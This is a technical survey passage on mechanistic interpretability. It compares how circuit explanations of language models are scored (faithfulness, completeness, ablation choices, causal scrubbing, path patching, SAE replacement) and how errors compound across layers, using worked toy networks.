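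They judged the circuit by three criteria. Let $F$ be the average logit difference between the two names, $M$ the whole model, and $C$ the circuit with all other heads mean-ablated.

**Faithfulness** requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46 logits, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For any set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, the incompleteness score

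$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the model has two separate routes to the answer and the circuit contains only one, the circuit can be perfectly faithful. But removing that route leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still has the other.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least once some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

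The circuit did much worse on completeness than on the other two criteria. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, produced small incompleteness scores, but a search that chose heads one by one to maximize the score reached 3.09 logits, almost all of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret the sets it found, which mixed heads from several classes.

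A smaller circuit that omitted the negative heads and some others differed from the full model by only 0.1 logits. It would have ranked above the larger circuit on faithfulness alone, but random removals easily showed that it was less complete.

Even the full circuit covers only the attention heads and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The MLPs stayed in place in every test, and the model couldn't do the task once the researchers removed all of those after the first layer. The 87% score is therefore for the 26 heads plus all twelve MLPs.

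### Heads that take over

Before settling on the circuit, Wang and colleagues removed all three main name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little now copied the right name to the output, and the negative heads reduced the logit difference by less. Wang and colleagues added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. They suspected the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, but they didn't test this.

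This compensation, often called self-repair, makes the effect of a single ablation a poor measure of importance. Suppose one head contributes 3 logits, and a backup contributes nothing while the first head works but 2.8 if it fails. Removing the first head lowers the total by only 0.2 logits and removing the backup has no effect, so a ranking by individual effects puts both near the bottom. Removing both lowers the total by 3 logits, and the interaction term accounts for 2.8 of that, or 93%.

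Path patching can still find the main head because Wang and colleagues' version freezes all the other heads, so the backup can't respond. This is why the name movers stood out when the researchers measured direct effects on the output, even though removing those heads did so little harm. But freezing hides the backup instead, because the backup has no direct effect to measure until the main head is gone.

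Redundancy can make a test misleading even when no head changes its behaviour. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a majority vote among several identical components determines the output. Any circuit containing a majority of them has an unexplained effect of zero, whatever the others do. Their measure therefore shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but it isn't evidence that the set is complete.

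### A threshold for each edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components, and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it replaces what flows along that edge with the activation from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the behaviour under study. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current graph and $H'$ the same graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

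$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the correct completion is a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

This rule handles interactions better than a ranking does, since it tests each edge in a model that already lacks the edges removed so far. It also implies a limit on the total damage. The search starts from the full model, where the divergence is zero. If $H_j$ is the graph after $j$ removals, the divergence after $m$ removals is the sum of the individual increases:

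$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_m) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_j) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{j-1})\big] < m\tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and 30,000 removals, the limit on the total divergence is 300 nats. This is too high to be useful, because even a model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats. To guarantee a total below 0.1 nats, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.000003.

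The actual divergence is usually far smaller than the limit, because most removals change almost nothing and some reduce the divergence. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used a different search to find a 385-edge circuit for the indirect-object task with a divergence of 0.22 nats. This was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size, which was therefore about 0.42 nats. The threshold is a poor guide to the quality of the final circuit, so researchers have to measure the circuit's divergence directly. ACDC computes this divergence during its search, but only on the prompts that guided the search, so a fair test needs new prompts.

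ACDC's result can also depend on the order in which it visits the edges. If either of two edges can do the other's job, ACDC removes the first one it visits, because doing so barely changes the output, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues found that order affected the result in one experiment, but the choice of activations used to replace those on removed edges mattered more. They tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly when the replacement activations came from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero when the replacements were zeros.

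### The score depends on the test

By 2024, researchers had tested circuits in many incompatible ways. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such test: how large the units are, whether to ablate nodes or connections, which values to substitute, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same combination.

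Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. In such a test, a head inside the circuit can still send information along connections that the circuit leaves out, so ablating connections is a stricter test. If a researcher instead runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's original activations, the restored information may travel along connections outside the circuit too. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that seemingly trivial differences in method can change the score a lot.

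The replacement values determine which information counts as missing. In the experiment with "The organization estimates that 40-", Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared patching in a different number with adding random noise to the number in the prompt. GPT-2 small normally assigns an 88.1% probability to the next token being a number. This probability fell to 82.5% when one head received the noisy input, but stayed at 88.0% when the head received a different number. The head seems to help the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen. It therefore belongs in an explanation of why the model predicts a number at all, but not of which number it predicts.

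Li and Janson argue that ablation does two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried. Spoofing inserts misleading information, or a combination of values that the later layers never received in training. Suppose a component always outputs 0 or 10, and the later layers produce nonsense if they receive 5. Mean ablation may insert 5, and the resulting damage is weak evidence of what the component contributed.

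To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)\big].$$

Here $M_a(X)$ is the model's output on input $X$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures its distance from the original output. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent. No ablation that ignores the current input can have a lower expected loss than fixing the component at $a^*$. If a method draws replacement values at random, its expected loss is the average of the losses at those values, which can't be lower than the minimum.

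On the indirect-object task, optimally ablating the median component caused 11% of the loss caused by zero ablation, 18% of the loss caused by resampling and 33% of the loss caused by mean ablation. If Li and Janson are right, most of the damage in those three standard tests comes from spoofing. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the best loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

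Switching to optimal ablation also makes Wang and colleagues' manual circuit look better by comparison. Under the other ablation methods, an automated search found circuits with fewer edges and about 85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better.

Despite its lower loss, optimal ablation isn't the right test for every purpose. It is the most lenient test that replaces omitted components with constants, because it chooses the constants that most help the task. In a working model those components take many values, so someone who wants to know how much they could hurt performance would learn more from resampling their values.

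### Noising and denoising

A test can also go wrong because of how components combine. Chen, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three cases in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In an AND gate, a component needs all its inputs; in an OR gate, any one input is enough; and in what they call an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

Most searches use noising, which starts from a normal run and corrupts one connection at a time. This detects every input to an AND gate, because corrupting any of them turns the gate off. It misses the inputs to an OR gate, because the other inputs keep the gate on. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time. It detects the inputs to an OR gate, because restoring any one of them turns the gate on, but misses the inputs to an AND gate, which needs all of them. Both methods detect the inputs to an ADDER gate.

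The smallest faithful circuit contains every input to each AND and ADDER gate but only one input to each OR gate, so a search that rewards only faithfulness and small size will discard backups by design. Chen and colleagues found that searches that test or learn edges individually kept one arbitrary input to each OR gate, while those that estimate effects from gradients kept none.

To remedy this, they run both searches and combine the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, the edges behaved as their labels predict. Removing one OR edge hardly changed the output, removing a second AND edge did little further damage, and removing a second ADDER edge did considerably more. The OR gates mostly joined heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, and the AND gates joined heads with different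 functions.

At equal size, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones, and removing them from the model did more damage, so they contained more of what the model uses. They also varied less between runs. With one search method and 1,000 edges, two noising circuits for the indirect-object task differed by about 90 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits. But the labels depend on each search's threshold. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will be mislabeled as AND or OR edges, so Chen and colleagues matched the number of edges. They acknowledge that other kinds of logic, such as an exclusive OR, don't fit the scheme.

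*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) finds circuits by linear regression instead of ablation. The method predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. It matches the accuracy of gradient-based methods on a benchmark with known circuits, using a fraction of the computation. The regression's residual combines the effects of components the circuit leaves out with those of any nonlinear relation. The size of the residual alone doesn't show which of these caused it, or how much either affects the output.

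### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Even a circuit that passes these tests may not be specific to one task. Li and Subramani examined this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours in a passage, and two sets of school science questions.

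For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They did this with whole heads and MLPs as the units (234 to 1,188 per model), and again with single MLP neurons (229,000 to 350,000 per model). One scoring method, EAP-IG, uses averaged gradients, much as Marks and colleagues did for SAE features. The other, RelP, is the rule-based alternative of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

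They then measured three things. Reuse is the share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost from ablating another task's circuit.

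| Units and scoring method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. Ablating the addition circuit harms performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but they vary across examples. About 96% of the neurons that score highest on a typical example are left out of the task's circuit, so averaging over examples discards most of the neurons that truncation had kept.

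The first result has a fairly simple cause in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLPs, and each circuit consists of the top 10%, or 24 components. EAP-IG selects almost only MLPs for every task, so the six circuits are nearly identical, and ablating any of them removes most of the model's MLPs. Too few MLPs remain to build a random control set with the same mix of MLPs and attention heads, so the necessity scores for these models are hard to interpret.

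The circuits in the other models vary more, but they still overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. Ablating the addition components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each remaining task, the ablation harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

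If even addition and science questions share most of their components, overlap between two circuits may only mean that every task needs the shared components. Researchers took this kind of overlap as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. For example, Li and Subramani cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which 78% of the heads in the indirect-object circuit also served a task about coloured objects.

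The scoring methods select very different components for the same task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task have an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56. A circuit can therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task. The choice of ablation mattered much less in this study, because repeating the tests with mean ablation instead of zero ablation left the main conclusions unchanged.

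For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features, leaving the error terms in place. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and equally specific. Their reuse averaged 17%, compared with 9% for neuron circuits, but was still far below the 91 to 100% for heads and MLPs in that model. Larger SAEs didn't help. The tests cover only small models and short answers, and larger models may have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

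A circuit found by averaging over examples can leave out the features that choose the answer, as happened in the indirect-object task. Ablating the 256 features in the task's circuit left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features, which the circuit kept, represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next.

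## Do these methods give the same figure for the same omission?

They don't, even for a network small enough to work out by hand. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network adds three terms:

$$y = a + b + c, \qquad a = x_1, \quad b = 0.3\,x_2, \quad c = -0.3\,x_2.$$

Since $b$ and $c$ always cancel, the output is just $x_1$. An explanation based only on $a$ predicts every output correctly, yet it leaves out two of the three terms.

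### Measuring the omission

Zeroing $b$ and $c$ together leaves $y = x_1$, so the error is 0. Zeroing $b$ alone leaves $x_1 - 0.3\,x_2$, which is off by 0.3 on every input, so the mean squared error is 0.09. Zeroing $c$ alone also gives 0.09. The separate errors add up to 0.18 while the joint error is 0, so the interaction term is −0.18. Mean ablation gives the same results here because $b$ and $c$ both average zero.

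Resampling takes the values of $b$ and $c$ from other inputs. If both come from the same input, they still cancel and the error is 0. If they come from separate inputs, with second values $x_2'$ and $x_2''$, the output becomes $x_1 + 0.3(x_2' - x_2'')$. Half the time the two values agree and the output is right. Otherwise it is off by 0.6, so the mean squared error is $0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.18$.

An attribution graph keeps $b$ and $c$ as error nodes, so the output error is 0. But the three terms have absolute sizes of 1, 0.3 and 0.3, so the error nodes account for $0.6/1.6 = 37.5\%$ of the influence on the output. The replacement score is therefore 0.625.

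Finally, someone who knows only that $b$ and $c$ each lie between −0.3 and 0.3 can't assume they cancel. In the worst case, the output differs from $a$ by 0.6.

The table repeats these figures and adds those for a second network, in which $c = +0.3\,x_2$. There $b$ and $c$ reinforce each other and the output is $x_1 + 0.6\,x_2$, so the explanation leaves out something that affects the output. All the errors are mean squares except the worst case, which is a distance.

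| Test | What it measures | $c$ cancels $b$ | $c$ reinforces $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero both | The error of a network without either term | 0 | 0.36 |
| Zero each alone and add the errors | The effect of removing each term while the other stays | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Resample both from one input | Whether the two terms jointly carry information the output needs | 0 | 0.72 |
| Resample from separate inputs | The same, without the usual relation between the terms | 0.18 | 0.54 |
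| Keep both as error nodes | The share of absolute influence that has no explanation | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Let both vary freely in their ranges | The largest error possible if only the ranges are known | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each of these figures is correct for a different question. If a researcher wants to know whether $x_1$ alone determines the output, the joint tests give the right figure for the cancelling network, which is 0. If an engineer plans to delete $b$ and leave $c$ running, the relevant figure is 0.09. The worst case matters when there is no evidence that the terms will keep cancelling.

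Summed single effects, absolute influence and the worst case are the same for both networks, so they can't be used to tell an omission that does no harm on this data from one that changes every output. Separate resampling gives different figures for the two networks, but its error is higher than that of joint resampling in the cancelling network and lower in the reinforcing network.

Even "irrelevant" can mean several things. Redwood Research points out that a researcher who thinks an activation is literally unused could test this by replacing it with a huge number. In the cancelling network, setting $b$ to 1,000 would ruin the output, so the explanation fails this test. The network does add $b$ to the output, although $b$ and $c$ normally cancel.

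### One method, several figures

A single method can also give different figures for the same omission. Causal scrubbing normally draws one random input for all the irrelevant parents of a node. If the output node adds $a$, $b$ and $c$ in one step, then $b$ and $c$ come from the same input and the error is 0. But a transformer's residual stream is a running sum, so a researcher could equally well write the network as $(a + b) + c$ and say that the intermediate sum represents $x_1$. Then $b$ is a parent of the intermediate sum and $c$ is a parent of the output, so the algorithm draws separate inputs for them and the error is 0.18, even though the network and the claim about $x_1$ haven't changed.

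Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this in path patching by using the same second input for every omitted path. This saves computation and ensures that splitting an irrelevant node into several nodes can't make it relevant. In their example, three components compute the same function, and a later node averages their outputs. A shared input gives an average that the network could produce, while three separate inputs may give one that later layers have never received.

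Another of their reasons is that paths can cancel. A layer might learn to erase information that is useless or harmful for prediction, and the original information and its erasure would then each look important when tested alone. In the example above, patching $b$ and $c$ together explains 100% of the effect. Patching only $b$ changes the output by 0.3 on average, compared with 1 for patching everything, so this hypothesis explains only 70%, even though it keeps more of the network. With squared differences instead of absolute ones, it would explain 91%.

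Attribution scores also depend on conventions. If $b$ and $c$ belonged to the same error node, they would cancel before absolute values were taken, and the unexplained share would be 0 instead of 37.5%. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the option of setting negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. The unexplained share is then $0.3/1.3 = 23\%$ when $x_1 = +1$. When $x_1 = -1$, it is 100%, because the edge from $a$ is negative and drops out.

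The convention can determine which terms a feature circuit contains. Take an input with $x_2 = +1$, where $b$ raises the output by 0.3 and $c$ lowers it by 0.3, and keep only terms whose effect exceeds 0.2. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) searches for features that push a later feature's activation up. Such a search would keep $b$ and drop $c$, making the output wrong by 0.3. The circuits in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) include nodes with effects of either sign, so both terms would stay. But for prompts built from a template, that paper averages each node's effect over the examples. If $x_2$ varied between examples, the average effects of $b$ and $c$ would be zero, and the circuit would omit both.

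The size of an effect also depends on the replacement value. Marks and colleagues insert the value from a second prompt when they have a matched pair of prompts, and zero when they have only one. If $x_2$ changes from +1 to −1, inserting the new value of $b$ lowers the output by 0.6, twice as much as zeroing $b$.

A researcher must also decide whether to compare outputs before or after averaging. Wang and colleagues compare the circuit's average logit difference with the model's. The closest equivalent here is the average of $x_1 y$, which measures how strongly the network favours the right sign. This average is 1 both for the full network and after zeroing $b$, because the resulting errors are positive on half the inputs and negative on the other half. The circuit would therefore score 100% even though every output has changed.

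This cancellation is sometimes deliberate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine studying where a model stores facts about animals by asking it which of two animals is bigger. Some components would favour an animal only because its name is a common word. If the dataset also includes questions about which animal is smaller, the effect of word frequency averages out, and the researcher can ignore it. Averaging first is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show whether the explanation reproduces each answer.

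### The methods side by side

The table below shows the usual form of each method.

| Method | What is discarded | What takes its place | Do changes reach later layers? | Judged over | Unit | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE error terms | The part of an activation that active features miss | Nothing if the error stays; zero if the reconstruction replaces the activation | Only if the error is removed or altered | A sample of text | Fraction of variance, or nats of loss | Identity with the error kept; otherwise an estimate |
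| Attribution graphs | Transcoder errors, pruned nodes, inactive features, the origin of attention patterns | Errors, attention and normalisation keep their recorded values | Only through fixed linear weights | One prompt at a time, sometimes averaged | Share of absolute influence | Identity for the output; an estimate of the effects of interventions |
| Causal scrubbing | Irrelevant parts, and differences between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | Activations from other inputs | Yes, along the unrolled paths | Random swaps within a dataset | Loss, or recovered fraction | Estimate |
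| Path patching | Paths outside the hypothesis | The same paths run on a second input | Yes, along the patched paths | Pairs of inputs | Change in output or loss, or proportion explained | Estimate |
| Circuit truncation | Components or connections outside the circuit | Zero, a mean, another input's value or a fitted constant | Yes | Prompts for one task | Logit difference, KL divergence or recovered fraction | Estimate |

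The identities are the least informative results because they hold however bad the explanation is. The estimates describe the sampled inputs and replacement values. None of the five methods, in its usual form, gives a useful bound on the error for other inputs.

The error can depend as much on whether changes reach later layers as on the replacement value. In the example, $c$ reads $x_2$ directly, so zeroing $b$ doesn't change $c$. Suppose instead that $c$ is a later layer that reads $b$ and subtracts it. Zeroing $b$ then also makes $c$ zero, and the error is 0. If a researcher freezes $c$ at its original value, as Wang and colleagues froze the other heads in path patching, the error is 0.09 again.

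Geiger and colleagues express all these methods, including SAEs, path patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis, in one formal language, causal abstraction. This makes it easier to state how two tests differ, but it doesn't provide a way to convert one test's score into the other's.

### Comparing scores from different papers

The following three scores cannot be used to rank explanations, because they measure different quantities and define zero differently, even though each looks like the fraction of a model explained. Wang and colleagues' circuit retained 87% of the model's performance, measured by a logit difference, where zero means no preference between two names. Redwood Research's full bracket hypothesis recovered 72%, measured by loss, where zero corresponds to shuffled labels. Ameisen and colleagues give a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million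 features. That score is a share of absolute influence, and zero means that all the influence in the graph starts in error nodes.

Two studies of the same mechanism can be hard to compare. Redwood Research and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues both tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The account scored 35% in one study and 28% in the other. Redwood Research used text where induction often helps and compared average losses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used ordinary text, averaged the absolute change on each token, and allowed the head that normally copies the previous token to use any earlier token. Any of these differences could explain the seven-point gap.

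The choice of inputs alone can cause a bigger gap than that. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested one improved version of their hypothesis on two kinds of token. On tokens where induction was useful, the unexplained effect was 0.219 out of a total effect of 0.907, so the hypothesis explained 76%. On uncommon words that had already appeared in the text, the unexplained effect was 0.777 out of 1.444, so the hypothesis explained only 46%.

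Miller and colleagues got very different scores for the same indirect-object circuit on the same task when they varied the ablation method. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, which also kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, so it isn't a success. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, while computing the mean over more prompts raised it.

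The order of averaging and dividing also mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's, while Miller and colleagues also tried dividing on each prompt and then averaging, which gave much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but the average of 75% and 200% is 137.5%. On a few real prompts the percentage reached the tens of thousands. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

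The choice between zeroing and resampling a connection can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues re-examined a compiled transformer on which ACDC, the automated circuit search, had done poorly with corrupted inputs. The network computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input, so resampling the connection leaves that information intact while zeroing destroys it. The original study had included this connection in the true circuit and therefore counted ACDC's omission of it as an error. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling instead, ACDC and two other search methods recovered it perfectly.

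A difference between two published scores is weak evidence that one explanation is better, unless the researchers used the same units, replacement values, inputs and baseline. It's safer to rerun both explanations under the same test, and better still under several, because the ranking may reverse from one test to another.

Comparing several figures for one explanation can also show more than any one of them alone. In the cancelling network, an unexplained share of 37.5% together with a joint error of 0 suggests that the omitted terms offset each other. The next step is to check whether they also do so on other inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that cancelling paths count as unimportant only on the data they tested. Suppose $c$ is really −0.3 times the sign of $x_2$. Every figure for the cancelling network stays the same, because $x_2$ is always +1 or −1 in the tested data. But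 if $x_2$ is 5, then $b$ is 1.5, $c$ is still −0.3, and the output is off by 1.2. That is twice the worst-case figure, which was based on $b$ never exceeding 0.3.

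## How do errors grow from layer to layer?

In the network $y = a + b + c$, an error of 0.3 in one term causes an error of 0.3 in the output. In a transformer, an error at layer 3 also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers can enlarge it, shrink it or turn it into a different error. When an explanation replaces every layer, each replacement adds its own error and works on inputs that earlier replacements have already altered.

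### One term per layer

Let $f_1, \dots, f_L$ be the original layers and $g_1, \dots, g_L$ their replacements. $F$ is the final residual stream of the original model and $G$ that of the replacement model. Now swap the layers one at a time, starting at the bottom. After $k$ swaps, the hybrid model $H_k$ runs the first $k$ replacements and then the remaining original layers. Since $H_0 = F$ and $H_L = G$, the total difference is a sum of $L$ steps:

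$$G - F = \sum_{k=1}^{L} (H_k - H_{k-1}).$$

Two neighbouring hybrids differ only at layer $k$. Both receive the same activation $\tilde{h}_{k-1}$, which the earlier replacements have already changed. One applies $g_k$ to it and the other applies $f_k$, and then the same original layers, written together as $T_k$, process the result:

$$H_k - H_{k-1} = T_k\big(g_k(\tilde{h}_{k-1})\big) - T_k\big(f_k(\tilde{h}_{k-1})\big).$$

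Each term is therefore one layer's error after the later original layers have acted on it. The identity is exact for errors of any size.

A bound follows directly. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the length of the local error, $g_k(\tilde{h}_{k-1}) - f_k(\tilde{h}_{k-1})$, and let the sensitivity $S_k$ be the largest factor by which $T_k$ can stretch it. Then

$$\|G - F\| \le \sum_{k=1}^{L} S_k\, \varepsilon_k.$$

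If every layer stretches errors by the same factor $s$, then $S_k = s^{L-k}$. The table gives the bound for a local error of 0.01 at each layer.

| Factor per layer | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 337 |

At a factor of 0.8, the total never exceeds 0.05 however deep the network is, because old errors shrink as fast as new ones are added. At 1.5, doubling the depth from 12 layers to 24 multiplies the total by about 130. The factor also determines which replacements are most worth improving. In the 12-layer network, the first three layers account for 71% of the total at a factor of 1.5, and the last three account for 52% at a factor of 0.8.

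The errors reach these totals only if they all point the same way at the output. If they are independent and average zero, their squares add instead, and at a factor of 1 the typical total for 12 layers is $0.01 \times \sqrt{12} \approx 0.035$. Independence is doubtful for SAEs, though. Information stays in the residual stream for many layers, so SAEs at neighbouring layers may well miss the same feature.

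The local error in this bound is the online error, measured on the activations each replacement receives when the earlier replacements are running. Researchers usually measure the teacher-forced error, which is easier to measure and gives each replacement the original model's activation instead. The two can be very different. Suppose the first original layer outputs 1.0 and its replacement outputs 1.1. The second original layer doubles its input. Its replacement also doubles inputs up to 1.05, but above that an extra feature switches on and the output is 3. The original model therefore outputs 2, and the replacement model outputs 3. By the identity, the first layer's error of 0.1 becomes 0.2 after doubling, and the second layer's online error is $3 - 2.2 = 0.8$, which gives the correct total of 1. The second layer's teacher-forced error is 0, so using it would predict a total of only 0.2.

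Teacher-forced errors give the right total if you replace the layers from last to first. But each error then passes through later layers that are already replacements, so the bound needs the replacements' sensitivities instead of the original layers'. In the example, the second replacement turns a difference of 0.1 into 1, a factor of 10, while the original layer's factor is 2. Replacements whose features switch on abruptly may often behave like this. Li found that with TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero usually changed which features the next SAE selected.

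### Replacing several layers at once

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) directly compared teacher-forced and online replacement. They trained ordinary SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and at sets of four to seven layers in Gemma 2 9B. They also trained residualised SAEs (ReSAEs), which are designed for joint use.

Much of a later activation is predictable from an earlier one, because the residual stream carries it forward. For each pair of neighbouring selected layers, Poduval and colleagues fit a linear map $A$ and a constant $c$ that predict the later activation from the earlier one. They then train the later SAE only on the remainder:

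$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A h_m + c).$$

When the SAEs run together, the method makes this prediction from the previous reconstruction, subtracts it from the arriving activation, encodes the remainder and adds the prediction back. Suppose the previous reconstruction has an error $e$, which the layers in between turn into roughly $Ae$. The arriving activation and the prediction both shift by $Ae$, so the subtraction removes the shift, and the next SAE receives an input much like those it was trained on. Adding the prediction back returns the earlier error to the stream, but it causes less new error.

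Replacing all four layers with ReSAEs, using 320 active features per layer, raised Pythia-1.4B's cross-entropy on the test text from 2.260 to 2.398 under teacher forcing. ReSAEs beat ordinary SAEs in this test at every number of active features, even though they explained less of the variance (78 to 86%, against 82 to 90%). In online replacement, which was harder, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320.

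The gap between the two modes was clearest in Gemma. ReSAEs raised the cross-entropy by 0.026 to 0.058 under teacher forcing, depending on which layers the researchers replaced, and by 0.743 to 1.093 online, at least twelve times as much. Ordinary SAEs did worse online, raising it by 1.591 to 2.371.

Teacher forcing is an especially easy test for SAEs on the residual stream. Such an SAE's reconstruction replaces everything the later layers receive. If this happens at every token position, the reconstruction at layer 18 overwrites the effects of those at layers 0, 6 and 12. With ordinary SAEs and clean inputs, the score for four layers is then the score of the last SAE alone. With ReSAEs, however, each reconstruction includes a prediction from the one before, so earlier errors still reach the last layer.

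Poduval and colleagues also measured the interaction term, which is the damage from replacing all the layers together online minus the sum of the damages from replacing each layer alone. For ordinary SAEs in Pythia, the term was large and negative, especially with few active features, so the joint damage was well below the sum. For ReSAEs with 80 or more active features, the term was much closer to zero.

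This is compatible with the Gemma results because the comparisons are different. When a researcher replaces only layer 0, the resulting error still passes through all the later original layers, so the damage from that one replacement already includes any growth along the way. The interaction term measures only the additional effect of combining the replacements. When it is negative, the joint damage is less than the sum of the separate damages, though it may still be many times the teacher-forced damage.

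The negative term has several possible explanations. Two SAEs may lose the same information, which the model can lose only once. A later SAE can output only combinations of its own features, so it may remove part of an earlier error. The loss may also level off once the predictions are already poor, which would fit with the term being most negative for the sparsest SAEs. Poduval and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

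A negative interaction term therefore doesn't show that an explanation is good. The ordinary SAEs had the larger negative term, but they also did more damage online, except at the sparsest settings. A term near zero is useful because it lets a researcher predict the joint damage from tests of single layers. The term isn't always negative. In the bracket-matching network that Redwood Research studied, two additions to the hypothesis did more damage together than separately.

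*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) found the same contrast in a 12-layer image model when it replaced MLPs with transcoders. Accuracy stayed close to the original when the replacements covered only the last two or last five layers, but dropped when they covered every layer and every image patch. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave similar results. The early layers seem harder to replace, so the number of layers replaced may not fully explain the drop.

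### How replacement models respond to a push

An attribution graph avoids this growth in error on the prompt it was built for, because the local replacement model adds every error term back. The model's activations then match the original's exactly, but its response to a change can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing the residual stream at one token position in both the local replacement model and the original, with attention patterns frozen. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compared the resulting changes between the two models.

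They used three kinds of perturbation: a push along the direction a feature reads, a push in a random direction, and a change to an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic, because a random push may fall in directions where the model is hardly active, and the replacement model is most sensitive to a push along the direction a feature reads.

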